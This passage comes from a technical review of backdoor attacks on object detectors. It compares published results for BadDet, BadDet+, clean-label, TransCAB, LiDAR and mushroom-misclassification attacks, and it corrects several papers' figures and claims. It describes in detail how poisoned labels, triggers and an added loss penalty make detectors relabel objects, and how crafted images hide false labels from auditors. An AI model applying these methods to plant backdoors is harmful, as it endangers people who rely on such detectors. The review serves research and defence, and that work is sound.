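Chan and colleagues attribute the lower success on COCO to the dataset's many small objects, and the trigger itself can make such objects harder to find. The RMA trigger was 29 pixels square, so it covers 82% of an object 32 pixels square. Even at half strength, it blurs most of what the detector needs to find the object.

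According to the paper's text, GMA always has a lower attack success rate (ASR) than RMA on the same detector and dataset, but the table gives 75.7% for both on YOLOv3 with VOC 2007. The tie looks suspicious because GMA's target-class AP on triggered images, scored against the attacker's labels, is 53.0, almost 23 points below its ASR. In the other seven cases, the two measures differ by at most 10 points. Somebody may have copied the RMA figure into the GMA column. If so, the true rate is probably between 50% and 60%, the statement in the text is correct, and fewer objects carried both labels than the published figures imply.

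### Why one distant trigger is harder to learn

The single GMA trigger mostly did worse than the RMA trigger, even though it measured 49 by 49 pixels and had nearly three times the area. Chan and colleagues attribute this to its position in the corner, which is often far from the objects whose labels it has to change.

The structure of Faster R-CNN makes that plausible. It classifies each proposed region from the image features inside that region's box. A trigger on a car changes those features directly, while a trigger in the corner of the image can change them only through the earlier convolutional layers. Each of those layers combines information from a small neighbourhood, and the trigger's influence tends to weaken with distance. With the trigger in the corner, the features inside the box also continue to show an ordinary car.

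A distant trigger should reduce ASR less on one-stage detectors if each of their predictions draws on a wider part of the image. On COCO, moving from RMA to GMA lowered ASR by 15 points on Faster R-CNN and by 11 on YOLOv3. Wang, Shen and colleagues reran both attacks in *FBAO* and found a sharper contrast. At an IoU of 0.5, GMA had a higher ASR than RMA on YOLOv5, with 57.6% against 53.3% on COCO and 53.6% against 45.9% on VOC. On Faster R-CNN, GMA had a lower ASR than RMA, with 19.0% against 28.2% on COCO and 15.2% against 32.8% on VOC. A distant trigger therefore seems to weaken the attack mainly on detectors that classify regions one at a time, though two detector families are too few to settle it.

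### Poisoning rate, trigger and target class

Chan and colleagues varied one setting at a time on Faster R-CNN with VOC 2007. The poisoning rate strongly affected every attack. Trigger size mattered most for the generation and disappearance attacks, while RMA still worked reasonably well with a trigger only 5 pixels square. Lowering α to 0.1, which makes the trigger almost invisible, reduced the success of redirection only slightly. Replacing the chessboard with a picture of a Pokéball, a sun or a watermelon barely changed the results.

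| Setting | RMA: ASR | RMA: clean mAP | GMA: ASR | GMA: clean mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target "person", fixed trigger position | 88.2% | 67.2 | 61.5% | 66.4 |
| Target "person", random trigger position | 88.3% | 67.3 | 58.9% | 66.1 |
| Target "sheep", fixed trigger position | 85.2% | 67.5 | 69.4% | 63.0 |

In the test of random positions, the trigger's position varied in both the training and test images. The result shows that a detector can learn a trigger with no fixed position, but not that a backdoor trained with the trigger in one corner will respond to it elsewhere. Random placement also didn't help GMA, even though the trigger must sometimes have landed on or near an object. The need to recognise the trigger anywhere in the image may have offset any gain from its being closer to objects.

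"Sheep" is a much rarer class than "person", so the attack doesn't seem to need a target class with thousands of examples. But the two ASR figures are measured on different objects. When the target is "sheep", the attacked objects include every person in the test set, and "person" is the most common class.

The sheep experiment also suggests that GMA often adds a label without removing the old one. Against the true labels, AP for "sheep" fell to 4.9 because the detector reported so many false sheep, but mAP over all twenty classes was still 52.5, so the other nineteen classes averaged an AP of 55. AP cannot exceed recall, so in the average class the detector still gave more than half of the objects their original label, although some of those labels may have had low scores. If that average also held for the pooled objects, the attack replaced the original label on at most 45% of them, while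 the ASR was 69.4%. With RMA, mAP against the true labels was only 25.3, which suggests that a trigger on the object replaces the old label far more often.

### Fine-tuning on clean images

Many developers download a detector trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it on their own images. Chan and colleagues simulated this by taking detectors trained on poisoned COCO data and fine-tuning them on clean VOC data.

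| Attack | Faster R-CNN: ASR before | Faster R-CNN: ASR after | YOLOv3: ASR before | YOLOv3: ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMA | 62.8% | 18.1% | 59.4% | 17.6% |
| GMA | 47.4% | 13.9% | 48.5% | 14.5% |
| Object generation | 95.4% | 93.8% | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| Object disappearance | 80.0% | 63.0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |

The abstract says that fine-tuning on another clean dataset "cannot remove the backdoor hidden in the object detection model". This is fair for object generation, and disappearance also largely survived, but it is misleading for redirection, because both redirection attacks lost about 70% of their success on both detectors. The table may understate that loss, since success was measured on COCO test images before fine-tuning and on VOC images afterwards, and redirection otherwise works better on VOC. The paper's conclusion says more accurately that transfer learning cannot entirely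 remove the backdoor.

Part of the remaining 14% to 18% is probably still due to the backdoor, not ordinary confusion. In the *FBAO* experiments, detectors trained without poison gave the target label to only 3% to 6% of triggered objects. The comparison is rough because those experiments used a different trigger and a looser IoU threshold.

Chan and colleagues attribute the loss to differences in what the datasets include under the same class name. By their account, "tv" in VOC includes computers and monitors, while in COCO it means only television sets, so a trigger trained to redirect COCO televisions fails on VOC's broader class. As evidence, they cite the success rate of 5% for "tv" against 38% for "car".

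This explanation fits some of the other results. Generation puts the trigger on empty background, so no object's features need to match between the datasets. The disappearance attack hid only persons, and a person looks much the same in both. But "car" also means much the same in both datasets, so if mismatched classes were the main cause, the attack should have redirected cars almost as often as it did before fine-tuning. It redirected only 38% of them. Chan and colleagues also do not give success rates for each class before fine-tuning, so the two percentages do not show how much the rate fell for either class, and televisions may have been hard to redirect from the start.

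Fine-tuning may retrain the decision between classes, which redirection depends on more than disappearance does. COCO has 80 classes and VOC has 20, so the developer has to replace or adapt the final classification layer. That layer then learns from clean images to classify car features as "car", and no triggered images train it to do otherwise. Fine-tuning on clean COCO images would show whether this retraining or the mismatch between class sets weakens redirection. The classes would match exactly, so redirection should survive if the mismatch was the problem and fade if retraining was.

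### Triggers that are hard to see

A chessboard on every car is easy to spot in a training set. Wang, Shen and colleagues instead hide the trigger in the frequencies of the image. A Fourier transform splits a patch of an image into an amplitude spectrum, which records how strongly each spatial frequency is present, and a phase spectrum, which largely determines where edges and shapes appear. The attack mixes the amplitude of the object's region, A_s, with that of random noise, A_t:

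A_poisoned = (1 − α)A_s + αA_t, with α = 0.10

The phase is unchanged, so the object still looks almost the same. Each object gets a different noise image, so the detector has to learn a statistical property of the region rather than a fixed pattern. The poisoning rate was 20%.

For this attack, the table below gives the share of attacked objects that the detector labeled as the target class with an IoU of at least 0.5, and the share that it gave the target label in a poorly placed box. Clean mAP also uses an IoU threshold of 0.5.

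| Detector and dataset | Well-placed target label | Misplaced target label | Clean mAP, backdoored | Clean mAP, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, COCO | 69.1% | 3.3% | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| YOLOv5, VOC | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.5 | 78.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 71.6% | 1.8% | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 58.6% | 5.9% | 69.6 | 70.5 |

The study ran two controls at an IoU threshold of 0.3. Detectors trained without poison reported 3.1% to 5.9% of triggered objects as the target class, and backdoored detectors did so for 0.5% to 1.7% of objects without the trigger. The effect therefore needs both the poison and the trigger. Wang, Shen and colleagues did not count how many objects also kept their original label. They assume that a misclassified object must score higher for the target class than for its own, but this may not hold for YOLOv5, which scores each class independently.

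The paper also overstates its weakest result. It gives 63.04% as the minimum success rate at an IoU threshold of 0.8, but its table lists that figure for a threshold of zero. The lowest success rate of any run was 58.15% at 0.5 and 35.71% at 0.8.

The reruns of RMA show that comparisons between attacks need caution. On Faster R-CNN with COCO, Wang, Shen and colleagues measured a success rate of 28.2%, less than half the 62.8% that Chan and colleagues had reported. That gap is larger than most gaps between different attacks. In the rerun, the detector gave another 51.6% of the attacked objects the target label but placed the box badly, so the trigger evidently did evoke the target class. Almost any new attack will look good when compared with such a rerun.

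Shin (2024), in *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection*, reports much higher success with a trigger that is also nearly invisible, but assumes an attacker who controls training. A small network, g, generates the trigger for each image, and a mask, μ, confines it to the chosen objects:

T(x) = x + μ(o) ⊗ g(x), with every change in g(x) no larger than ε

The limit ε was 0.02 for Faster R-CNN and 0.01 for the two YOLO detectors. The attacker trains g together with the detector, so the trigger adapts to whatever the detector learns most easily. Training also gives equal weight to clean and triggered versions of the images, which is much more poisoning than relabelling 20% or 30% of a dataset.

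| Detector, tested on VOC 2007 | ASR for misclassification | Clean mAP, backdoored | Clean mAP, no backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 95.02% | 74.62 | 75.29 |
| YOLOv3 | 96.52% | 90.31 | 91.04 |
| YOLOv5 | 96.23% | 90.59 | 91.43 |

Shin also used "person" as the target class, but defines success as any misclassification of an object that the detector had classified correctly without the trigger, so a car reported as a bus would count. Most of the changes were probably to "person", because the altered labels trained the detector to predict that class, but the ASR alone does not show this.

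Any attack on single objects can run into two problems during training. First, when boxes overlap, a trigger on one object spills into its neighbour, whose label is unchanged. Shin avoids this contradiction by poisoning every object that overlaps a poisoned one, then every object that overlaps those, and so on. Second, the detector might learn to create a new "person" box wherever the trigger appears. To discourage this, Shin applies the trigger to the whole image 20% of the time and changes every label.

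### A deadly mushroom reported as edible

In *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models* (2026), Dridi, Bennaceur and Ben Hassouna limited redirection to one source class. They trained YOLOv7 on photographs of five mushroom species and made it report *Amanita phalloides*, the death cap, as the edible *Russula delica*. The trigger is a cross-hatched circle in the mushroom's dominant colour. The attacker uses SAM, a model that outlines objects in images, to find the mushroom's shape, and places the circle at its centre. The attacker then changes the class in the annotation but not the box. In their scenario a dishonest contractor trains the whole model, but the backdoor needs only altered images and labels.

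In the test, the detector labeled every triggered death cap as edible, a recall of 100%. Precision for the edible class was also 100%, and AP was 99.6. Dridi and colleagues do not report the number of mushrooms tested or the poisoning rate, and they did not check whether the detector also reported a death cap in the same place. They describe a physical attack only as a fictional scenario.

Their summary has clean mAP rising slightly, from 95.51 to 95.60. The baseline figure is probably wrong, since the AP values for its five classes average 95.14 and the text elsewhere gives 95.10. Either way, the overall score suggests that the backdoor cost nothing. The two species involved in the attack show otherwise:

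| Clean images | Death cap, no backdoor | Death cap, backdoored | *Russula delica*, no backdoor | *Russula delica*, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 91.6 | 87.6 | 97.5 | 98.6 |
| Precision | 83.8% | 73.9% | 77.7% | 64.2% |
| Recall | 81.5% | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |

On images without the trigger, 36% of the backdoored detector's *Russula delica* detections were wrong, up from 22%. AP for that class still rose, presumably because the extra false detections ranked below the correct ones. The false detections were not necessarily death caps, since the detector now correctly identified nearly 95% of those. But a buyer who compared only mAP would have accepted a detector that had become less reliable at identifying an edible mushroom. Comparing precision for each class would have revealed the problem.

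### Why correct labels make redirection harder

False labels can give a poisoned dataset away. A clean-label attack avoids them by changing only the images and leaving every annotation correct.

In *Attacking by Aligning*, Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) used correctly labelled training images for both disappearance and generation attacks. For disappearance, they scattered triggers over parts of the images with no annotated objects, so the detector learned to treat the trigger as background. When the trigger later appears on a car, the objectness score falls and the detector can miss the car. For generation, they put the trigger on real objects of the target class, so the detector learned to treat it as a sign of that class.

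| Detector, COCO | ASR, disappearance | ASR, generation | Largest loss in clean mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 93.5% | 99.1% | 0.9 |
| YOLOv8 | 85.9% | 96.3% | 0.5 |
| DETR | 50.7% | 94.2% | 0.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 77.0% | 91.9% | 0.2 |

The generation attack put triggers on every example of its target class, "hair dryer", which is so rare that this altered only 0.16% of the images. The disappearance attack required altering 10% of the images for the YOLO detectors and all of them for DETR and Faster R-CNN. Both attacks still worked after fine-tuning on 21,000 clean images, with success rates of nearly 100% for generation and over 90% for disappearance.

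Redirection is missing because it requires the trigger to have both effects on the same object, such as suppressing "car" and raising "person". The disappearance method places the trigger only on background, and the generation method places it only on objects of the target class. Neither produces a training image in which a car carrying the trigger is labeled "person", and no such image can exist if the labels are correct. A detector trained for generation might well add a "person" label to a car that carries the trigger, but its training would not have taught it to drop "car". Cheng and colleagues tested generation only on background where the detector had previously found nothing.

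Correct labels also weaken the association a detector learns between the trigger and the target class. *Checkerboard* (2026), a study of clean-label attacks in general, explains that the trigger has to compete with the genuine features of that class. A detector can recognise a labelled person from the head, arms and legs, so it gains little from also learning the trigger. When an attack falsely labels a car as a person, only the trigger predicts that label, so training strongly favours learning it.

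The *TransCAB* (2022) attack gets around this by showing the auditor and the detector different pictures. Training software usually shrinks large photographs to a standard size, and an attacker who knows the size and the method can craft a photograph whose content changes when it shrinks. In the full-size picture, the auditor sees a dining table correctly labeled "dining table". In the smaller picture, the same box contains a person wearing the trigger, so the detector trains on a false label. The paper reports success rates above 90% for both disappearance and misclassification with as little as 0.14% of the dataset poisoned. Inspecting the images after resizing would expose the mismatch.

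### Redirection with correct labels in LiDAR

Parsons and Li (2026), in *Mirage*, report redirection with every label kept correct, but in a detector that uses LiDAR. LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points, in which the detector draws three-dimensional boxes. In KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, they redirected pedestrians and cyclists to the target class "car".

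Parsons and Li designed a trigger that already resembles a car to a detector, so that it could overcome competition from real car features. They trained a substitute detector to recognise cars, then started with a one-metre-radius ball of 250 points and adjusted the points until the substitute detected a car there. They added this trigger to real, correctly labelled cars in 16 of 3,260 training scenes (about 0.5%) and fine-tuned PointPillars, the detector under attack, on the poisoned data.

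An attack counted as successful if the detector no longer found the pedestrian or cyclist and predicted a car within three metres of the trigger. The test used 100 scenes for each class. As a control, Parsons and Li repeated the experiment with a ball of random points.

| PointPillars, score threshold 0.1 | Reported as a car | Disappeared with no car |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, designed trigger | 63% | 37% |
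| Pedestrians, random trigger | 29% | 71% |
| Cyclists, designed trigger | 83% | 15% |
| Cyclists, random trigger | 55% | 45% |

The average success rate was 73% with the designed trigger and 42% with the random one. This measure is stricter than the usual ASR in requiring the original label to vanish, but looser about the position of the box. A car-sized box shares little space with a pedestrian's own box, so most of these cases would fail the IoU test used for camera images. They look more like a disappearance combined with a generated car than a changed label on the same box.

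Both triggers made nearly every pedestrian and cyclist disappear, which suggests that a dense ball of extra points overwhelms the few points that a person normally returns. The designed trigger is better at making a car appear in their place. It may not need a backdoor for that, because its designers optimized it to look like a car to a detector that had never seen poisoned data. Parsons and Li do not report how an unpoisoned PointPillars responds to the same trigger. Without that control, it is unclear how much of the 73% is due to the backdoor and how much to the trigger's direct effect.

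It is also unclear how much the poison reduces clean accuracy. Mean AP fell from 63.6 to 57.5 with the designed trigger and to 55.9 with the random one. Parsons and Li attribute essentially all of the loss to fine-tuning, because the random control lost even more. But the control's training data also contained triggers, so measuring how much of the six-point loss comes from the poison would require fine-tuning on untouched scenes.

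The attack transferred less well to SECOND, a detector that keeps more information about height than PointPillars does. The designed trigger succeeded 47.5% of the time and the random one 56.5%, even with 10% of the scenes poisoned and a car accepted up to five metres away. When the score threshold was raised from 0.1 to 0.5, the designed trigger did better than the random one, at 25.5% against 8%. All of these tests added the trigger's points to recorded scenes by computer, so it is still unknown whether a real object could produce the same effect.

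## Experiments that check whether the original class is still reported

In January 2026, Dunnett and colleagues reran the *BadDet* redirection attack and counted how often the detector still reported the attacked object's original class. On COCO, an FCOS detector gave 99.45% of triggered objects the target label, but it also gave 75.94% of them their original label. In the street example, the detector would nearly always report a person where the car is parked, and about three times in four it would also report the car.

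*BadDet+* proposes an attack that adds a penalty on the original class during training. With this penalty, the attack success rate (ASR) hardly changed, while the true detection rate (TDR) fell almost to zero. These two rates determine the other figures in the table to within a percentage point.

| FCOS on COCO | BadDet | BadDet+ |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 99.45% | 99.28% |
| TDR | 75.94% | 2.78% |
| Target class only (complete redirection) | 23.5% to 24.1% | 96.5% to 97.2% |
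| Both classes | 75.4% to 75.9% | 2.1% to 2.8% |
| Target class missing | 0.55% | 0.72% |

The pattern was similar on the other detectors. BadDet's ASR on Faster R-CNN was 99.48%, but its TDR was above 40% on both Faster R-CNN and DINO, so it completely redirected fewer than 60% of the objects on each. With BadDet+, TDR was at most 3.18% on all three detectors.

How much it matters that the detector still reports the original class depends on what the attacker wants. A vehicle that brakes for anything labelled "person" will brake even if the detector also reports the original car. An attacker who wants a vehicle to run a stop sign gains much less if the detector reports both a speed limit sign and a stop sign in the same place.

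### How one object gets two labels

FCOS and DINO score each class independently, so a single box can pass the threshold for "car" and "person" at once. Training on a relabelled car does push the "car" score down, but not necessarily far enough. In their mitigation paper, Dunnett and colleagues give the basic form of the classification loss for independent scores:

L = −log σ(z_y) − Σ_{c≠y} log(1 − σ(z_c))

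Here y is the labelled class, z_c is the network's raw output for class c, and σ converts that output into a score between 0 and 1. When the attacker changes the label from "car" to "person", "car" moves into the sum on the right, so a high "car" score increases the loss. But the training set also contains many ordinary cars with nearly the same features, and these raise the "car" score. The detector can therefore give "person" a high score while the "car" score falls only partway.

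Many detectors make several predictions for one object. *Beyond mAP* (Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues, 2022) traces this to training. FCOS treats many positions inside an object's box as positive examples. The region proposal network in two-stage detectors does the same with neighbouring anchors, the preset boxes it starts from. Each prediction gets its own class scores, so on an attacked car, a prediction centred on the trigger may have "person" as its top class while one further to the side still has "car".

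Non-maximum suppression (NMS) usually works within one class, so if a detector labels an object with both the original class and the target class, both labels remain in the output. Jena and colleagues call this category hedging. They found that models do it without any attack, because many systems output every class that scores above a threshold or the few highest-scoring classes for each object.

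Developers have had little reason to remove these extra labels, since average precision (AP) barely penalizes them. When Jena and colleagues replaced ordinary NMS with a softer version, the detector made 5 more correct detections and 286 more false ones, but AP did not fall, because the false ones ranked low. They also point out that the developers of DETR gained two points of mAP by replacing every "background" prediction with its next most likely class, which makes the detector report 100 objects in every picture.

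Applying NMS across classes would remove most duplicates by keeping only the higher-scoring label. On an attacked car, that label could well be "person", so this filtering might turn a harmless-looking duplicate into a complete redirection. TDR therefore depends on the filters applied after the network as well as on the backdoor.

### Why BadDet scored higher than in 2022

In 2022, BadDet redirected only about 60% of objects on COCO. Some of the increase to 99% probably comes from better detectors. A detector can mislabel only the objects it finds, so one that misses many objects cannot reach a high ASR. BadDet used a Faster R-CNN built on VGG-16, an older image network, and with the backdoor its clean mAP was 36.1 at an IoU of 0.5. The Faster R-CNN in the rerun had a similar score without poison, 37.0, but on the much harder average over IoU thresholds up to 0.95.

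The rerun also left out the small objects that Chan and colleagues blamed for their lower success on COCO. Its trigger covers at most about 1% of a square object, whereas the 2022 trigger covers 23% of a 60-by-60-pixel object. The 2022 trigger was also half transparent and sat in the corner of the object, while the rerun on COCO put a blue square at the centre.

The confidence threshold may also have contributed. Chan and colleagues required a score above 0.5. Dunnett and colleagues use each detector's default threshold in their mitigation paper. A threshold below 0.5 in the rerun would have raised both ASR and TDR.

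The rerun may also understate how well the first version of BadDet removed the original label. The 2022 results on COCO imply that, for the 79 classes other than "person", mean AP against the true labels fell from about 36 on clean images to about 5 on triggered ones for Faster R-CNN, and from about 53 to about 10 for YOLOv3. Extra "person" boxes cannot lower the AP for "car", so most of the "car" boxes had probably disappeared or dropped far down the ranking. The patch itself explains little of this drop, since a trigger of the same size hid very few people from detectors trained without poisoned data.

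The amount of poison probably explains the difference. Chan and colleagues altered every non-target object in a poisoned image. Dunnett and colleagues kept the default poisoning rates of earlier attacks but altered only one object per image, so even a rate of 100% would alter only about 14% of the objects in COCO. The comparison between BadDet and BadDet+ is still useful because both altered one object per image, but 75.94% is not a reliable estimate of how many labels survived the original attack.

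### The penalty on the original class

BadDet+ keeps the false labels and adds a term to the training loss that lowers the score of the original class directly. Dunnett and colleagues write the objective in simplified form as

L(θ) = E_clean[L_det] + λ · E_triggered[P]

where θ stands for the detector's parameters, L_det is the ordinary detection loss, and E denotes an average over the clean or the triggered training images. The penalty P looks at every prediction whose box overlaps a triggered object by more than a set IoU. Each one contributes

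φ(z) = −log(1 − σ(z − τ)) = log(1 + e^(z − τ))

where z is the raw output for the object's original class and τ is a threshold on the same scale.

The slope of φ, σ(z − τ), determines how strongly training pushes down the original class's score. When z is 3 above the threshold, the penalty is about 3.05 and the push is at 95% of full strength. At the threshold it is still at 50%, so training keeps lowering a score that has just become too low to report. At 3 below the threshold, it falls to 5%. Confident "car" predictions on a triggered car therefore receive nearly all of the push.

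The penalty applies to every prediction that overlaps enough, including boxes to the side that might otherwise still be labeled as a car. It is zero for objects without a trigger.

Faster R-CNN needs a different version because its softmax depends on the differences between raw outputs. Lowering the output for "car" achieves nothing if all the other outputs fall by the same amount. The attack therefore penalizes the log-odds of the original class against all the others together:

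ℓ = z_y − log Σ_{c≠y} e^(z_c)

The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to ordinary detection. When λ is zero, only the false labels remain, and the attack is BadDet with a different training schedule. Dunnett and colleagues used 1 for FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DINO, and 0.001 for YOLOv5. They fine-tuned working detectors on data in which half of the images were poisoned.

The attacker must control the training code to add this penalty, which lengthens training only slightly. An epoch of training on COCO took 0.11 minutes longer for FCOS, 0.16 for Faster R-CNN, 2 for DINO and 12 for YOLOv5. The finished detector has its usual structure and needs no extra computation when in use.

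BadDet+ had two advantages over BadDet in the main comparison, control of the loss and a higher poisoning rate. The tests at different poisoning rates help separate their effects.

### What the theory explains and where it falls short

Dunnett and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the penalty, which they offer as intuition and not as an exhaustive proof. It assumes that the last layer of the detector is linear. A prediction has a list of features h, and the raw output for class c is z_c = w_c · h, where w_c is the list of weights for that class. With the features held fixed, the penalty changes the original class's output during training at the rate

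dz/dt = −λ σ(z − τ) ‖h‖²

Every factor after the minus sign is positive, so the penalty always pushes the original class's score down on a triggered object. Ordinary training may push it up. The argument depends on ordinary training being nearly finished, so that its push is close to zero.

With a softmax, lowering the original class's logit by γ multiplies the ratio of every other class's probability to the original class's by e^γ. Suppose a prediction on the parked car has probabilities of 0.80 for "car", 0.15 for "person" and 0.05 for "bus". Lowering the logit for "car" by 3 changes them to about 0.17, 0.63 and 0.21. "Person" is now the most probable class, but only because it was already ahead of "bus", and the ratio between those two is still three to one.

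Dunnett and colleagues conclude from this step that the detector reports the target class once the original class's score is low enough. That conclusion also depends on the false labels. The penalty does not refer to the target class, so it can make "person" easier to report without favouring it over "bus". The theory explains how the original label disappears, but the new label has to come from the ordinary loss on relabelled objects.

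The argument that clean predictions survive is less secure. It splits the features of a triggered object into a clean part and a trigger part:

h = h_clean + t

Objects without a trigger lack the trigger part, which the theory assumes is uncorrelated with the clean part. If the penalty changes the weights only in the direction of t, a clean car's score stays the same to a first approximation.

The penalty's gradient is σ(z − τ)h, which also includes the clean features. A triggered car still has wheels and windows, so lowering its "car" score also weakens the link between those features and "car", unless the clean cars in the training set restore it. The proof treats the gradient as if it pointed only along the trigger features, which does not follow from the formula in the preceding step. Real training also changes the earlier layers, which the theory holds fixed.

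DINO's clean mAP on COCO fell from 50.4 to 44.69, a drop of 5.7 points or about 11%, so the claim of unchanged predictions is too strong. The penalty may not be responsible for the whole drop. Dunnett and colleagues found no significant loss of mAP relative to BadDet, so false labels or the additional training may account for much of it. Fine-tuning DINO on clean images for the same length of time would show how much comes from the training alone.

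The main theorem also understates how much poisoning the attack needs. According to the theorem, any poisoning rate and any penalty weight above zero will push the original class's score below the threshold once training has settled. The penalty does push the score down, but not necessarily that far. With very few triggered objects or a tiny weight, the ordinary loss could balance the penalty while the "car" score is still high enough to report.

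### Traffic signs and the exception of YOLOv5

Dunnett and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD), a collection of street photographs with labelled signs. They grouped the signs into broad classes and left out images containing "other-sign", a class so common that it would have unbalanced the training. As the trigger, they digitally added a blue square to the sign.

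One set of tests used fixed positions for the square, with separate detectors for a high square, a low square and squares in both positions. Another set placed the square at random within the sign's box in both training and testing. In each pair of figures below, the first is the average for the fixed positions and the second is the result for random positions.

| Detector, mAP without a backdoor | Attack | Clean mAP | ASR | TDR | Completely redirected |
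|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, 58.5 | BadDet | 55.2 / 53.5 | 93.3% / 84.9% | 34.5% / 67.0% | 59–66% / 18–33% |
| FCOS, 58.5 | BadDet+ | 56.4 / 55.9 | 96.4% / 93.1% | 6.8% / 17.0% | 90–93% / 76–83% |
| Faster R-CNN, 55.3 | BadDet | 48.7 / 47.5 | 95.7% / 94.0% | 85.7% / 97.9% | 10–14% / 0–2% |
| Faster R-CNN, 55.3 | BadDet+ | 54.0 / 53.5 | 97.8% / 97.0% | 4.1% / 9.1% | 94–96% / 88–91% |
| DINO, 59.3 | BadDet | 58.1 / 54.1 | 94.1% / 83.4% | 5.8% / 14.4% | 88–94% / 69–83% |
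| DINO, 59.3 | BadDet+ | 57.0 / 53.4 | 95.7% / 90.4% | 2.0% / 5.4% | 94–96% / 85–90% |
| YOLOv5, 60.9 | BadDet | 56.3 / 54.9 | 96.6% / 93.3% | 3.1% / 7.6% | 93–97% / 86–92% |
| YOLOv5, 60.9 | BadDet+ | 57.8 / 57.2 | 92.0% / 87.0% | 7.5% / 14.0% | 84–92% / 73–86% |

BadDet on Faster R-CNN gave the most extreme result. With random triggers, the detector gave 94% of the signs the target label and still reported the original class for 98%. The backdoor redirected almost nothing, having learned to generate an additional detection that happened to fit the sign.

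Faster R-CNN's duplicates probably arose because different boxes on the same sign received different classes, or because a low threshold let through a weak second label. Independent class scores cannot be the main cause, since Faster R-CNN is also the only one of the four detectors with a softmax.

BadDet+ also reduced clean accuracy less than BadDet did on three of the four detectors. The difference was largest on Faster R-CNN, where BadDet with fixed triggers lowered accuracy by 6.6 points and BadDet+ lowered it by 1.3. On DINO, BadDet+ lowered accuracy by about one point more than BadDet. With random triggers, both attacks lowered DINO's mAP by more than 5 points.

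Random placement made both attacks less complete on every detector. The theory predicts that a detector trained with randomly placed triggers will respond about equally well to triggers anywhere. BadDet+ came close to this on Faster R-CNN, but on FCOS its TDR rose from 6.8% to 17.0%.

BadDet+ outperformed plain BadDet except on YOLOv5. There, plain BadDet reached a higher ASR and left fewer original labels, though it lowered clean mAP by 1.5 to 2.3 points more than BadDet+ did. An attacker who can only alter the training data can therefore redirect nearly all objects to the chosen class, at least on this detector and dataset.

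Dunnett and colleagues attribute the differences between detectors partly to how training pairs predictions with objects. DINO pairs each object with one prediction, so the classification loss for a relabelled sign falls on that prediction alone. FCOS and Faster R-CNN spread the loss over several predictions, some of which can keep the original class. Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv5, says YOLOv5 matches objects to grid cells and anchors and allows a wider range of centre positions than earlier versions did, which lets one object match several anchors. This design does not fit the one-to-one group, where Dunnett and colleagues place YOLOv5 with DINO. Their later mitigation paper groups it with FCOS as a detector that matches by geometry.

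One-to-one pairing alone also does not explain DINO's results. BadDet left the original label on more than 40% of DINO's objects on COCO but on only 5.8% of the signs with fixed triggers, even though the pairing method was the same. The datasets differ in classes and object sizes, and the training schedules also differed, so any of these could be involved.

The other proposed cause is the loss function. FCOS and DINO use focal loss, which gives less weight to predictions that are already nearly right. In its usual form, it multiplies the loss for a wrong class with score s by s². A leftover "stop" score of 0.3 on a relabelled stop sign therefore counts for 9% of what it would under binary cross-entropy, which YOLOv5 uses. Training YOLOv5 continues to lower the original class's score when focal loss would have little effect. This could plausibly explain YOLOv5's low TDR under BadDet, but Faster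 R-CNN, which also does not use focal loss, produced the most duplicates.

It is harder to explain why the penalty made the attack on YOLOv5 worse. Dunnett and colleagues suggest that the penalty duplicates the effect of binary cross-entropy and drives the scores to extremes, but their explanation refers to a weight of 1, and the YOLOv5 detectors in these tests had a weight of 0.001. The training procedure may also have contributed. For BadDet+, they first trained a clean detector on the signs and then fine-tuned it on poisoned data, which gives the backdoor a different starting point from training on poisoned signs throughout.

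### Changing the poisoning rate, the weight and the trigger

Raising the poisoning rate did not make BadDet match BadDet+ on every detector. In tests on MTSD with random triggers, BadDet's ASR rose and its TDR fell as the rate increased, but FCOS and Faster R-CNN still reported many signs twice at 100%. BadDet+ reduced TDR much faster on these two detectors, so its higher default poisoning rate cannot account for its whole advantage. The gap between the attacks was smaller on DINO, where BadDet mainly needed a higher poisoning rate to reach a similar result. On YOLOv5, BadDet was generally better at low rates but lost more clean accuracy.

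Dunnett and colleagues conclude that BadDet redirects effectively only on DINO and YOLOv5, and only with more than 50% of the images poisoned. Their MTSD results do not support the 50% threshold. If BadDet used its original poisoning rate of 30% there, as their description of the default settings implies, then that rate was enough to completely redirect between 86% and 92% of signs on YOLOv5, even with random triggers. They also describe BadDet+'s TDR as "high" when discussing the poisoning rates, which must be a slip, since their tables show low values and an attacker wants a low TDR.

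Even at a rate of 100%, the other signs in each picture keep their correct labels, so the detector can still learn the original classes from them.

To test the penalty weight λ, Dunnett and colleagues poisoned every eligible image and increased λ tenfold at a time from 0.001 until training failed. FCOS and DINO gave fairly stable results between 0.001 and 10. Faster R-CNN was more sensitive, and on YOLOv5 the balance between clean accuracy and redirection changed markedly above 0.01. Dunnett and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the two detectors' cross-entropy losses, which already penalize wrong classes heavily. An attacker could probably use one weight for many detectors that train with focal loss but would have to tune it for others.

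They chose the blue square because a later test on photographed signs required it, but it was the weakest trigger for redirection. With random placement on FCOS, switching from blue to green raised ASR from 93.1% to 98.2% and lowered TDR from 17.0% to 5.9%. Complete redirection rose from 76–83% to 92–94%. Red, yellow and multicoloured squares also worked better than blue on both FCOS and DINO.

Dunnett and colleagues describe the effect of the trigger's appearance as minimal, which is true of ASR but not of how often FCOS still reports the original class. They had expected red and yellow to blend into the signs. Blue is also a common sign colour, which may have made the original trigger harder to recognise. The multicoloured square did more harm on DINO, where clean mAP was 49.3, ten points below the detector without a backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues suspect its pattern lost too much detail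 at a small size for the detector to learn it cleanly.

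## Experiments with movable triggers, selectable targets and text-prompted detectors

Most of the backdoors described so far respond to a trigger in one place and redirect the detector to one target class, which the attacker picks from a fixed list before training. Later studies loosen these limits. Letting the trigger work anywhere in the image reduces the attack's success only a little, but letting the attacker choose freely among many pairs of source and target classes reduces it much more.

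### A trigger that works anywhere in the image

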